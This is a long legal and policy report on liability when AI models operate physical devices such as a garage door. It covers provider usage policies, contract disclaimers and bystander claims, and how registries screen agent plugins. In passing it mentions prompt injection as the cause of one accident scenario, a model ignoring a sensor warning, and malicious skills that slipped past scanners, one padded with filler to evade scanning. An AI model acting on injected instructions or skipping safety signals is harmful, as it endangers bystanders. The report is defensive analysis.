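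### OpenAI's rule on human review

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban developing, procuring or using weapons. They also prohibit automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", including actions that materially affect a person's safety. They have no separate section on machines.

OpenAI lists twelve sensitive areas, most of which involve decisions about people, such as employment, credit and migration. The closest to the garage is "product safety components", which describes the obstruction sensor better than the door. A homeowner who replaced the sensor with a camera and let a model decide whether the way was clear would probably need human review. The list is only illustrative, so OpenAI could also require review of an ordinary command to close the door, but a homeowner reading the list would have little reason to expect that. OpenAI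 doesn't specify what the reviewer must be able to see or whether the review must come before the action.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set a more flexible duty for people who use its own agents. These users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences" and are responsible for what the agents do. This requires more care with a garage door than with a lamp, but leaves the user to decide how much more. Someone who connects ChatGPT to a home through a custom app does so at their own risk.

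Since November, OpenAI has also required prior approval for services that let other people access its models directly. Applications that only use a model to power their own features are exempt. Home Assistant is probably exempt, because it uses the model to run a household assistant and does not resell access. A business that passed customers' requests to OpenAI through its own account might need approval. OpenAI could ask about physical safeguards during the approval process, which would be easier than inspecting each customer's equipment, but this is not in its policy.

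### Google and Meta

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which cover developers who connect their own software to Google's models, include a section called "Hardware Safety". It covers "Robotics Models", meaning models that can be used to control robots or other robotic hardware. The section was not in Google's terms of May 2024. The 2026 terms took effect on 23 March, and ConductAtlas found them still in place on 21 October.

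Customers must accept that Google has not tested these models with every kind of robot, that the models may behave unpredictably, and that operating their hardware is "completely at your own risk". They may not use the models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for a model that interprets a robot's surroundings and plans its tasks, repeats the ban.

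A strict reading would rule out many useful robots, since a machine strong enough to lift a box can usually hurt someone. Yet Google evidently expects businesses to use Gemini Robotics ER 2. Its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempt the model, when used on Google's enterprise platform, from the usual ban on commercial use of preview products. The terms don't define the line between ordinary commercial use and safety-critical use.

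It is also doubtful whether the hardware section covers the garage door opener. The definition of a robotics model could include any Gemini model that can issue tool calls, but Google's documentation applies the term to its specialised robotics line, and few people would call a door opener a robot. Google offers this route to Gemini "for professional or business purposes, not for consumer use", so a homeowner who connects it to Home Assistant appears to break the terms even if they only use it to dim a lamp. Google also forbids customers of its agentic services from automatically bypassing requests for human confirmation. Google's general rules, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), do not mention machinery.

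Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download a copy and run it on their own computer. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm, including the operation of "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has the same ban. Neither policy covers Meta's newer Muse models.

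Unlike Anthropic, Meta makes no exception for closely supervised equipment. A factory that let Llama run a press would break Meta's rule even with a trained operator, an emergency stop and a limit on force, although the same arrangement could comply with Anthropic's. Meta's policy does not define "heavy machinery". The term probably does not cover a domestic door opener, though the policy's broader wording about bodily harm might.

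| Provider | Closest rule | Human involvement | Does it cover the garage door? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conditions on machinery that can strike or crush | A qualified person who can watch and stop it | Yes, unless a person approved the command |
| OpenAI | No unreviewed high-stakes actions affecting safety | Human review | Unclear |
| Google | No safety-critical use of robotics models | Supervision by the user | Probably not, but this route to Gemini is not for consumers |
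| Meta (Llama) | No operation of heavy machinery | Makes no difference to the ban | Probably not as heavy machinery, but possibly as a risk of bodily harm |

None of these rules would have required anyone to warn the neighbour of the danger. Anthropic requires customers to disclose the use of AI to people who receive high-risk advice or decisions, but not to people standing near a machine. Meta requires known dangers to be disclosed to a system's end users, but the neighbour is not an end user. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER*, a guide for developers, makes them responsible for keeping the area around a robot safe. It also requires them to notify bystanders and get their consent before the robot sends their image or voice to Google. A visitor to a home with such a robot should therefore be told about its camera, but the notice need not mention its arm.

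### The rifle that took spoken commands

In January 2025, OpenAI cut off a developer who had connected its technology to a motorised rifle mount. *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* (Tangermann) describes a video in which the developer, known online as STS 3D, told ChatGPT that they were under attack from the front left and front right. The mount then turned and fired what appeared to be blanks in both directions.

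OpenAI told Tangermann's publication, Futurism, that its policies prohibited weapons projects and barred customers from using its models to "automate certain systems that can affect personal safety". The current policy has no equivalent of the second restriction. OpenAI could still cut off the rifle's builder under the weapons ban, but somebody automating an ordinary machine would now fall under the rule on high-stakes actions, which permits automation with human review. According to Tangermann, OpenAI had removed an even broader ban, on activity with a "high risk of physical harm", about a year before the rifle appeared.

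The case shows that a provider can act against an obvious violation, but it is weak evidence that providers can find violations on their own. OpenAI said it had "proactively identified" this one before Futurism asked about it, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the company had viewed the video, which had already spread widely. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether its monitoring had detected the violation before it saw the video. A homeowner who automates a garage door is unlikely to attract similar public attention.

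### What a provider can see

Anthropic receives the homeowner's request and the device details, so its software could flag tool calls that move a door. But the company couldn't tell whether the homeowner could see the door, had a way to stop it or had left the obstruction sensor in place. It could therefore often detect that its conditions might apply, but would rarely know whether a customer had met them.

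Anthropic's researchers had the same difficulty when they studied agents. They took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers' software and had Claude rate the risk of each from 1 to 10. One of the riskier groups, with an average score of 4.8, involved moving metallic sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories. The researchers could not tell real actions from simulated ones. They also had no reliable way to link separate requests from the same agent, and could not see whether a person checked a command after it left Anthropic.

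Claude classified 73 per cent of the calls as having a human involved in some way. That figure is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The study also left out groups of actions that too few customers performed, so an unusual use such as closing garage doors might not appear.

OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring, according to the change history in its policy. Registration could have revealed a plan to control a door before the application was used. Requiring it would be far more burdensome now that so many people build their own systems, and it would still depend on developers describing their applications honestly.

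Google also enforces its rules with a combination of automated systems and human review, according to its help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It logs paying developers' prompts and the model's responses for a limited time to detect violations. It notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, who can appeal. Anthropic can warn a customer, or slow, suspend or end their access, on suspicion alone. Losing access could be disastrous for a company whose product depends on one model, but a hobbyist can often switch to another provider in an afternoon.

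### After the weights are downloaded

A hobbyist can also switch to a downloaded model, as Gizmodo pointed out in its report on the rifle. The model's developer then has no account to suspend and no tool calls to inspect. If the homeowner ran Llama on a computer in the house, Meta would learn about the garage door only if somebody told it. Meta's policy gives an email address for reporting violations.

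Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main models. The policies contained 127 distinct restrictions, but only seven developers explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Developers that published their weights banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for those that did not. Klyman suggests several reasons for this difference, including that a developer has less to lose from a ban it cannot enforce against individual users.

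A developer could sue over a breach of its licence, but such licences rely on copyright, and it was unclear whether copyright protects model weights. Klyman expected companies to comply anyway to avoid legal trouble, but thought the policies were much less likely to change how ordinary people behave. Some developers attached no usage restrictions to their models.

Klyman compares these policies with public libraries' rules for their 3D printers, some of which forbid printing guns. One difference is that a librarian can look at what comes out of the printer. Klyman argues that developers use the policies to shift responsibility to users, who are often poorly placed to take it on. The homeowner, for example, can test a safety sensor but has no practical way to find out how often a model fails to act on its signal.

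Klyman also found that developers rarely explained how they enforced their rules, though they have disclosed somewhat more since. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. An earlier edition reported 1.45 million for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans.

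These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. Anthropic does not break them down by rule, so they do not show whether it has ever banned anyone for connecting Claude to dangerous equipment. Other companies are no more open about such matters, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scored 13 developers on 100 measures of transparency. The subjects they disclosed least about included how people use the models after release and what effects that use has.

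## Do terms and disclaimers protect a provider when a bystander is hurt?

After an accident, a provider can cite its usage policy and the other terms the homeowner accepted, even if it has never checked whether customers follow the policy. These terms can greatly reduce what the provider owes the homeowner, but they do much less to reduce what it owes the neighbour, who never agreed to them.

### Four kinds of clause

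Anthropic has two main sets of terms, and which one applies depends on how the homeowner connects Claude. The *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover Anthropic's own apps, which a homeowner can link to the house through the Model Context Protocol. The *Commercial Terms of Service* cover API keys, the codes that let other software, such as Home Assistant, use the model. Anthropic does not offer API keys for consumer use, but a hobbyist who signs up for one still accepts the commercial terms.

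Providers use four kinds of clause to limit their risk. The first is a warranty disclaimer. A warranty is a promise about quality, and the law adds some warranties to a sale even if the seller makes none, such as a promise that goods are fit for their ordinary use. A company that supplies its service "as is" tries to remove these warranties. If Claude ignored the motion sensor, the homeowner could not easily sue Anthropic for breaking a promise that Claude would work.

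A cap on damages limits what a customer can recover after winning a claim. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude all damages as far as the law allows, then cap its total liability at $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater. A customer who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120, however serious the loss.

An indemnity is a customer's promise to pay the provider's costs if an outsider sues. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic can invoke this promise if the claim relates to a breach of the usage policy or to the customer's inputs, which might include a request to close up for the night. The customer's indemnity has no limit, while Anthropic's own liability to the customer is normally limited to a year's fees. Anthropic also promises to defend its business customers, but only against intellectual property claims. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI asked customers to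 cover any claim related to an application they had built, even if they had broken no rule.

Finally, the terms may require the customer to acknowledge a risk. Consumers who use Claude accept that its actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", and that they should not rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. That is reasonable advice for a draft email, which the user can check before sending, but nobody can check whether Claude closed a garage door at the right moment until the door has moved.

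Free software has similar clauses. Home Assistant's developers publish its main code under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), and many plugin authors choose this licence or one like it. It excludes liability for damages under every legal theory except where the law requires it, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. In variant (b), where the plugin reverses the door, the licence could therefore defeat a claim by the homeowner against the volunteer for ordinary carelessness.

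| Clause | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, commercial | Google, Gemini for developers | Apache licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | "As is" | "As is" | "As is" | "As is" |
| Most the customer can recover | Six months' fees or $100 | Twelve months' fees | Six months' fees | Nothing, unless the law requires it |
| Who must reimburse | Any user, for claims related to their use | Any customer, for claims over inputs or policy breaches | Businesses only | Only redistributors who offer their own warranty or similar cover |
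| Risk the user accepts | Actions may go wrong | The customer must judge whether outputs are suitable | Robotics models may act unpredictably | All risks of using the software |

### Why the neighbour can still sue

A contract binds the people who agree to it, so the homeowner and Anthropic cannot agree to take away the neighbour's right to sue. The wording of the clauses reflects this. Anthropic caps its liability "to you", meaning the user. The Apache Software Foundation uses the same phrase and defines "You" as the person or organisation exercising the licence's permissions. Neither definition covers the neighbour. The commercial terms also don't oblige the neighbour to go to arbitration, although Anthropic's business customers give up their right to a jury.

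The neighbour can't use the contract against the homeowner either. Google's general terms, which Gemini developers must also accept, give third parties no rights (Google, 2021). Even if the homeowner broke Google's rules, the neighbour couldn't sue over the breach and would have to prove negligence.

It would be less simple if the neighbour had a Claude account. Anthropic's cap covers claims "in any way related to" its services, and a lawyer might argue that this includes an injury caused by someone else's Claude. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, after a woman died from an allergic reaction following a meal at a restaurant in its Florida resort. The company said her husband had to take his claim to arbitration, partly because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. It dropped the argument after public criticism, so no court ruled on it. A judge would probably be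 reluctant to apply the terms of a person's chatbot account to an injury caused by a neighbour's garage door.

Even when the neighbour has no contract, the terms can affect who ends up paying. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and puts 60 per cent of the blame on the provider. Under joint and several liability, the neighbour collects the whole sum from the homeowner, who then asks the provider for its $60,000 share. The provider would argue that its liability cap limits this claim to $120 because the homeowner is a customer. A court might not let standard terms defeat the homeowner's right to a contribution, but the homeowner would have to litigate the point.

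Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* suggests that contracts are the best way for a developer and its customer to divide foreseeable risks. A reader objected that this misses the central question, which is what a developer at fault owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. The objection is a good one in the garage example, because a contract could divide the costs efficiently between the provider and the homeowner without giving the neighbour any compensation.

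### When the customer is the one injured

The limits on disclaimers matter most if the door hits the homeowner or a family member. In the United States, the best-known case is *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors*, which New Jersey's highest court decided in 1960. Claus Henningsen bought a Plymouth, and his wife Helen was hurt when the steering failed while she was driving it. The sale contract replaced the usual warranties with a promise to repair or replace defective parts.

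The court refused to enforce the disclaimer. *Sales*, a note by Odgers in the Michigan Law Review, reports that the court also extended the warranty to the buyer's family and to others who used or rode in the car with his consent. The unequal positions of the two sides mattered to the decision. New Jersey Courts describe the warranties of the period as narrow contracts that buyers could not negotiate, and few people negotiate with an AI company today.

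*Henningsen* does not settle the neighbour's case, because the neighbour was not using the door. But strict liability does not depend on a sale contract, so if the court accepted that the hosted model is a product, the disclaimer would be irrelevant to the neighbour's claim.

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every US state has adopted, contains a similar protection. In the version published by the New York State Senate, a limit on consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is "prima facie unconscionable", meaning a court will presume it is too unfair to enforce unless the seller shows otherwise. Anthropic's consumer terms choose California law, and Section 2719 of the California Commercial Code has much the same effect.

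The code applies to goods, so it clearly helps a homeowner injured by a faulty opener but may not help one suing over a hosted model. For services, California courts use more general rules. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the state's highest court held that a release signed in advance generally cannot excuse gross negligence. A provider's terms might therefore protect it from liability for ordinary carelessness but not for an extreme failure. A hosted model that moves a door has features of both software and a physical product. Hyperdimensional observes that courts threw out broad disclaimers for physical products decades ago but that such disclaimers still largely protect software companies.

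British law is simpler. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot use its terms or a notice to exclude or limit its liability to consumers for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A person also does not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to such a term or knowing about it, which weakens acknowledgements of risk. Calling a service "not for consumer use" would not necessarily avoid these rules, because a court would look at whether the homeowner was really acting for business. But the Act restricts only businesses, so a volunteer could still rely on the Apache licence against the homeowner.

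The EU's new product liability directive also protects bystanders. According to Product Law Perspective, a law firm's blog, a business cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract. In variant (a), an "as is" clause would therefore not protect the model provider from the injured person's claim if the court found the model defective. The rule does not stop the provider from asking the homeowner for reimbursement afterwards.

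### The usage policy as evidence

The terms don't bind the neighbour, but both sides could use them as evidence. A provider would present its usage policy as a warning. Anthropic, for example, could show that it had told the homeowner to have a qualified person able to watch the door and stop it, a precaution that might have prevented the injury. The provider would argue that its model was reasonably safe when used as instructed, and that the homeowner should bear most or all of the blame.

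Some US courts have accepted arguments of this kind. In *Hood v. Ryobi* (1999), a man removed the guards from a new electric saw despite warnings in the manual and on the saw, and the blade flew off and injured him. A federal appeals court applying Maryland law ruled for the manufacturer because its warnings were clear and would have prevented the accident if he had followed them. The court did not expect the company to design the saw for customers who ignored plain instructions.

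A model provider would have more difficulty with this defence. Ryobi put its warnings on the saw, where the customer would see them while working, but a usage policy is a long web page that a homeowner may have accepted months earlier without reading. The acknowledgement that Claude's actions may go wrong also doesn't mention the specific danger in variant (a), that the model may ignore a sensor's warning. And the man injured by the saw had chosen to remove its guards, whereas the neighbour had no say in how the homeowner set up the door.

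The neighbour would use the same policy to prove that the provider foresaw the accident. Anthropic's rules specifically mention doors and gates that can strike or crush someone nearby, and they warn customers about prompt injection, the cause of the accident in variant (d). Anthropic would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen either danger. Google's general terms are less useful to the neighbour. They ban any use in which a failure "could lead to death, personal injury, or environmental damage". Read literally, that includes a garage door, but the examples given are nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support. Such a broad ban shows that Google was worried about injuries in general, but doesn't show that it had household doors in mind.

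Foreseeing misuse can create a duty to design against it. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver allegedly using the app's "speed filter", which displayed a user's speed on photos, hit another car at more than 100 miles per hour. The man injured in the other car had nothing to do with the app. Georgia's highest court held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design its product to reduce foreseeable risks, even those that come from a third party's misuse. It let the claim continue but did not decide whether Snapchat was liable. In a federal appeal over the same filter, the court decided only that Section 230 did not block the claim. Hyperdimensional overstates that ruling by describing it as a finding of liability.

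The neighbour would then argue that a warning cannot replace a safer design. *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Martinez* (1998) supports this. A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, which a label on the tyre warned against, and the tyre exploded. The Supreme Court of Texas upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because it could have used a safer design. Under the Restatement (Third), too, a company that can reasonably remove a danger through design should do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves a significant risk.

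The hard part for the neighbour is identifying the safer design. The tyre company could have strengthened the part that grips the wheel, but if the model provider had added a confirmation prompt, the homeowner still could not have seen the garage. Training the model to give more weight to sensor readings is a better option. If tests showed that this would have prevented the error in variant (a) without making the model much less useful, the usage policy would be a poor defence. The policy would be a much better defence in variant (c), where the model had no information about the neighbour and the homeowner had disabled the obstruction sensor.

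A policy's date can also affect whether a court will admit it as evidence. Under the US federal rules of evidence, an injured person generally can't use safety measures taken after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. If the door had hit the neighbour in October 2026, Anthropic could try to exclude the version of its policy that took effect on 12 November. California's equivalent rule does not apply to strict liability claims, so a state court there might admit the same version in such a case.

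A vague policy is probably only slightly safer for a provider than a detailed one. Even without detailed rules to cite, a neighbour can use the published robot tests to prove that the harm was foreseeable, and the provider would lose its best evidence that it had warned the homeowner.

### What a hobbyist's promise is worth

If the neighbour wins against the provider, the provider could demand reimbursement from the homeowner, but it would have to show that the homeowner's promise to reimburse it covers the claim. California courts usually don't read a general promise of this kind as covering losses caused by the company's own active negligence, and the clause in Anthropic's consumer terms doesn't mention Anthropic's negligence. The promise in Anthropic's commercial terms excludes losses to the extent that they arise from Anthropic's own violations of law, wilful misconduct or breach of the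 agreement. In Britain and the EU, a court can refuse to enforce a standard term that is seriously unfair to a consumer. Google requires only businesses to reimburse it for claims involving Gemini, so a homeowner who is not running a business would owe it no reimbursement.

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the party that promises reimbursement also controls the defence and chooses the lawyers. If that party were a hobbyist, Anthropic would have to let them manage a case that might decide whether its model is legally a product, though it could reject a settlement that required it to admit liability. Anthropic would almost certainly prefer to pay for its own defence. Its consumer terms avoid this problem by allowing it to take over the case.

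Even if the promise is valid, the provider can collect only what the homeowner can pay. If the neighbour wins $100,000, the provider spends another $200,000 on lawyers, and the homeowner has $5,000 in savings, the provider could get a judgment for $300,000 but collect very little of it. State laws often protect at least part of the value of a home, and bankruptcy would usually cancel the rest of the debt. Suing a customer over a broken garage sensor would also be bad publicity. Insurance might increase what the homeowner can pay, but a policy that covers carelessness does not necessarily cover a promise made in a contract.

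The promise is worth more when the customer is a business, such as an installer of AI-controlled doors. Against a hobbyist, it may serve mainly as a deterrent. A homeowner sued by a neighbour might want to bring the provider into the case, but the provider could respond by demanding that the homeowner pay its legal fees.

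## Can platforms and device makers screen connections, and does screening make them liable?

A hobbyist's promise to cover a provider's losses is worth little after an accident, so suppliers have some reason to prevent dangerous connections. They can do this through gatekeeping, which means deciding which plugins, apps or devices may connect. A smart-home company can limit what outside software may control, and a device maker can close its interface. The operator of a plugin registry can review what it lists, and a model provider can keep a directory of tools it has checked.

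### Limits set by device companies

Google opened its smart-home service, Google Home, to outside AI agents on 16 September 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* that any agent supporting the Model Context Protocol can connect, including Claude and the open-source agent OpenClaw. A connected agent can access every device and its event history but cannot unlock doors.

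Early access is open only to US subscribers to a $20-a-month plan. They have to create a project in Google's cloud service and credentials for the agent, though Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration. Google warns that the connection can cause "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

A ban on one action is simple to enforce and works whatever the model outputs. But Google has to choose the banned actions in advance, and unlocking a door mainly creates a risk of burglary. Neither this ban nor the PIN for opening doors through Google's voice assistant would have helped the neighbour.

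The Chamberlain Group, which sells garage-door openers under the Chamberlain and LiftMaster names, imposed a much broader restriction in October 2023, when it blocked all unauthorised apps from myQ, the online service that controls its openers. Its chief technology officer wrote in *A Message About our Decision to Prevent Unauthorized Usage of myQ* (Phillips, 2023) that the block would improve performance and reliability for more than 10 million users. A November update added that unauthorised apps served 0.2 per cent of users but had produced more than half of the service's traffic. Apps from approved partners kept working.

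Phillips did not mention injuries, but a device maker could have a safety reason for a similar block. The maker can test its own app with its own openers, but it can't control a volunteer's update. In variant (b), where the plugin reverses the door, a block that kept the homeowner from using the plugin would have prevented the accident, but it would also have blocked every plugin that worked properly.

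### What ClawHub's scans found

OpenClaw users can install plugins, called "skills", from a public registry, ClawHub. A skill is mainly a document of instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts attached. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such skills, reports that ClawHub had no automated scanning at first. After researchers found malware there, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal to scan the skills, but said this was "not a silver bullet".

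*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the fuller system that followed. VirusTotal combines the results of about seventy antivirus programs and similar services. A second scanner searches the code and text for dangerous patterns, and a third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, assesses what the instructions would allow an agent to do. ClawScan then uses a language model to weigh all three results and rate the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

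These scans can detect physical danger, as they did with *RealWorldClaw*, a ClawHub skill that lets an agent operate switches and small motors through a cheap circuit board. All 66 antivirus programs found it clean, but SkillSpector flagged the skill's main command for moving devices without asking for confirmation. SkillSpector's most serious warning was about a monitoring function that sends commands whenever a sensor reading matches a rule, with no human approval and no limit on how often it acts. The audit's advice was to start with harmless test equipment, keep motors and switches away from anything hazardous, and add an approval step.

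ClawHub's *JARVIS AI Skills* (2026) is an audit of a skill for controlling robot arms. The skill's description advertised collision detection, loads up to 500 kilograms and speeds up to seven metres per second. ClawScan issued a warning on 10 May because the package contained no control code, so nobody could check those claims. It also found no limits on force, speed or working area. The audit advised against connecting the skill to a real robot until users had obtained and reviewed the missing code, tried it in simulation and added physical safety controls.

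The advice in both audits is sensible, and much of it resembles Anthropic's conditions for physical equipment. But it is meant for people who are still deciding whether to install a skill, and it leaves that decision to them. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it rates malicious, but a plugin that openly offers to move a robot arm may be dangerous without being malicious.

ClawScan also doesn't run the skills it reviews, so it might miss the bug in variant (b). A reversed scale looks like ordinary code and is wrong only for a particular make of opener. To find it, someone would have to compare the code with the opener's documentation, or connect it to an opener and watch the door.

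### Anthropic's directory of connectors

Anthropic reviews connectors, which are plugins that give Claude tools through the Model Context Protocol, and lists them in a directory. The Anthropic Software Directory Policy requires every listed connector to comply with the company's usage policy, including its rules for high-risk uses. It also excludes connectors that transfer money, generate images, video or audio with AI, or serve advertisements, but has no separate exclusion for those that operate machinery.

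A developer can therefore list a connector for garage doors if it doesn't help customers break Anthropic's rules on physical equipment. But a reviewer can't tell from the connector whether a customer will supervise the door as those rules require.

New connectors are normally scanned automatically and then listed with a "Community" label. Anthropic reviews some useful ones more closely, with people testing each tool, and labels those "Verified". According to Anthropic's guide to these labels, verification "isn't a security audit" and developers can change their tools afterwards. If a developer introduced the reversed scale in an update, the connector could still have the "Verified" label from a test of the earlier version.

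A safeguard in the Anthropic review checklist might help. Claude always asks permission before using a tool its developer has labelled destructive, but can run a read-only tool without asking each time. However, the checklist defines destructive tools as ones that "modify or delete data". Closing a door is clearly not read-only, but it doesn't obviously modify data either, so developers of door connectors need a clearer instruction.

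A homeowner can also bypass the directory by pasting a connector's address into Claude. Anthropic labels these connectors "Custom" and does not review them. A rejected connector is therefore harder to find, but anyone who has the address can still use it.

### What certification tests

Certification usually covers a device, while registry review covers the software that controls it. Three programmes are especially relevant to smart homes, and all focus on whether products work together.

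| Programme | Who runs it | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group | Whether a device follows a shared technical standard |
| Works with Apple Home | Apple | Whether an accessory meets Apple's specifications for pairing, security and control |
| Works with Home Assistant | The Open Home Foundation | Whether a device works well with Home Assistant, preferably without the maker's online service |

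Authorised laboratories test Matter products against the standard, which has covered garage doors and gates since November 2025. Each certified device carries a digital certificate that lets a smart-home system confirm that the device is genuine. Apple accepts the Matter test results for its own badge, which spares manufacturers some duplicate testing.

None of these badges shows that a door will stop before hitting someone. Separate product safety rules cover that risk. In the United States, for example, federal rules require residential garage-door openers to reverse the door when it meets an obstruction.

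Certification could still have indirectly prevented the accident in variant (b). If the opener's maker had supported Matter, the homeowner could have connected the door without a volunteer's plugin. The maker would then have been responsible for translating the command and could have tested the translation on the actual opener.

### How much gets through

Published counts of malicious skills, as ClawHub's plugins are called, differ widely depending on what researchers count as malicious and when they look. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*, reports that the security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills in the registry and found that 341 (12 per cent) were malicious. All but six came from what appeared to be a single campaign. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew. *ClawdPwned* found only 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556.

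In a snapshot that Koc and colleagues took on 31 May 2026, the registry's own scanner, ClawScan, had rated 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, about 0.3 per cent, and another 25,504 suspicious. The apparent fall from Koi's 12 per cent does not show that scanning had solved the problem, because the registry had grown more than twentyfold, ClawHub had removed skills from earlier attacks, and ClawScan could have missed some of those that remained.

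Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. One contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made the file too large for many scanners to examine. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, measured how often ClawHub's three scanners agreed with people. They sampled 180 of the 276 skills whose exact files they could recover. Two annotators judged each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements and concluded that 69 needed human review. Across all 276 skills, the weakest scanner flagged an estimated 22 per cent of those that needed review and the strongest flagged 61 per cent.

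The best scanner missed nearly four in ten of the skills that the annotators judged to need review, a broader category than "malicious". The pool of skills was small and included only those whose current version matched an archive from March, so the rates may differ across the registry.

The scanners also rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that 82 per cent of the skills flagged by any of the three were flagged by a single scanner. SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones, while VirusTotal flagged 150. *RealWorldClaw* fits this pattern, since an antivirus program would not flag code merely for openly controlling a motor. To screen for physical harm, a registry needs a test designed for that purpose.

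A registry also cannot count on its users to find what the scanners miss. Xiong and Zhang found that 78 per cent of skills had neither a star nor a comment, so most show no sign that other users have examined them. Their text search suggested that 85 per cent of the readable skills involved some sensitive ability, such as running commands or using the network, though that does not make those skills dangerous.

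Review by a large company is not necessarily better. In 2020, Cheng and colleagues at Clemson University submitted 234 Alexa skills that broke Amazon's policies, and Amazon certified all of them. Their study, *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, mostly concerned harmful content and the collection of personal data. Because the researchers broke the rules on purpose, it doesn't show what share of Alexa skills broke them. A later study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, which Koc and colleagues summarise, also found weak vetting, and found that developers could change a skill's software after Amazon had approved it.

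### What stricter control costs

Chamberlain's block shows how hard it can be to stop owners from connecting a device they have bought. Home Assistant's *Removal of MyQ integration* (2023) describes how, for months, volunteers repaired the myQ plugin and Chamberlain broke it again. The project gave up and removed the plugin that December. It could not become an approved partner because Chamberlain charged a fee, which the project said it could not afford and opposed on principle.

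Home Assistant advised owners to buy ratgdo, a small controller that connects to the garage door opener with three wires. Owners then no longer needed Chamberlain's online service to control the door, but Chamberlain could not see the commands or block a faulty plugin that sent them.

Newer openers have made the workarounds more awkward. Chamberlain introduced a new encryption system, Security+ 3.0, in November 2025. Konnected, which makes garage-door controllers, has no compatible product and advises owners to fit an older opener if they can. OpenSprinkler's *Security+ 3.0* describes another workaround, in which OpenSprinkler's controller operates the door through a spare remote.

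Such workarounds could make a door more dangerous. An opener that receives a signal from a handheld remote may treat the command as coming from a person nearby, even if a model sent it. If the maker's app normally sounds a warning before closing the door from a distance, using the spare remote could bypass that warning. A documented interface that identified commands from software would let the opener apply stricter limits to them.

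Device makers can also use legal threats, and a letter from a large company can end a volunteer's project without any court deciding whether the project was lawful. Home Assistant's *Removal of Mazda Connected Services integration* (2023) reports that Mazda sent a volunteer a cease and desist letter over code for connecting to its cars' online services. Mazda also sent GitHub a copyright notice asking it to remove the code and all copies. The volunteer complied, and Home Assistant removed the plugin the next day.

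Anthropic promises in its partnership guide that listing in its directory will always be free and that one review process applies to everybody. However, it requires a connector to use its developer's own online service or one that the developer may legitimately pass requests to. This rule protects users from impostors, but it would probably also exclude volunteers like the one who wrote the garage-door plugin, who work out how to control another company's opener without permission.

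Bambu Lab's restrictions on its 3D printers led to a similar dispute over security and owners' control. In each case, the company can have a genuine technical reason for a restriction that also ties customers to its own products. Narrower measures, such as limiting the rate of requests to myQ or banning one dangerous command, often leave owners more freedom than closing the interface.

### Does control make a marketplace liable?

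US courts have mostly considered this question in cases about Amazon, which lets other companies sell through its website. In four well-known cases, the sellers were hard to find or sue, so the injured people tried to hold Amazon strictly liable.

In *Oberdorf v. Amazon* (2019), a woman sued after a dog collar broke and the leash sprang back, blinding her in one eye. Neither she nor Amazon could find the company that had sold the collar. A federal appeals court held that Amazon counted as a seller under Pennsylvania law, partly because it controlled the listing and could remove unsafe products. But the full court agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, and the parties settled in 2020 before Pennsylvania's highest court could decide whether Amazon was a seller.

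California's appeals courts have gone further. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a replacement laptop battery exploded and burned the buyer. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped it in an Amazon package. The court held that Amazon could be strictly liable because it was an important part of the chain between the manufacturer and the customer. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), another California court allowed a claim over a hoverboard that caught fire, even though the seller had shipped it and Amazon never handled it. The court reasoned that Amazon had controlled the sale in other ways and profited from it.

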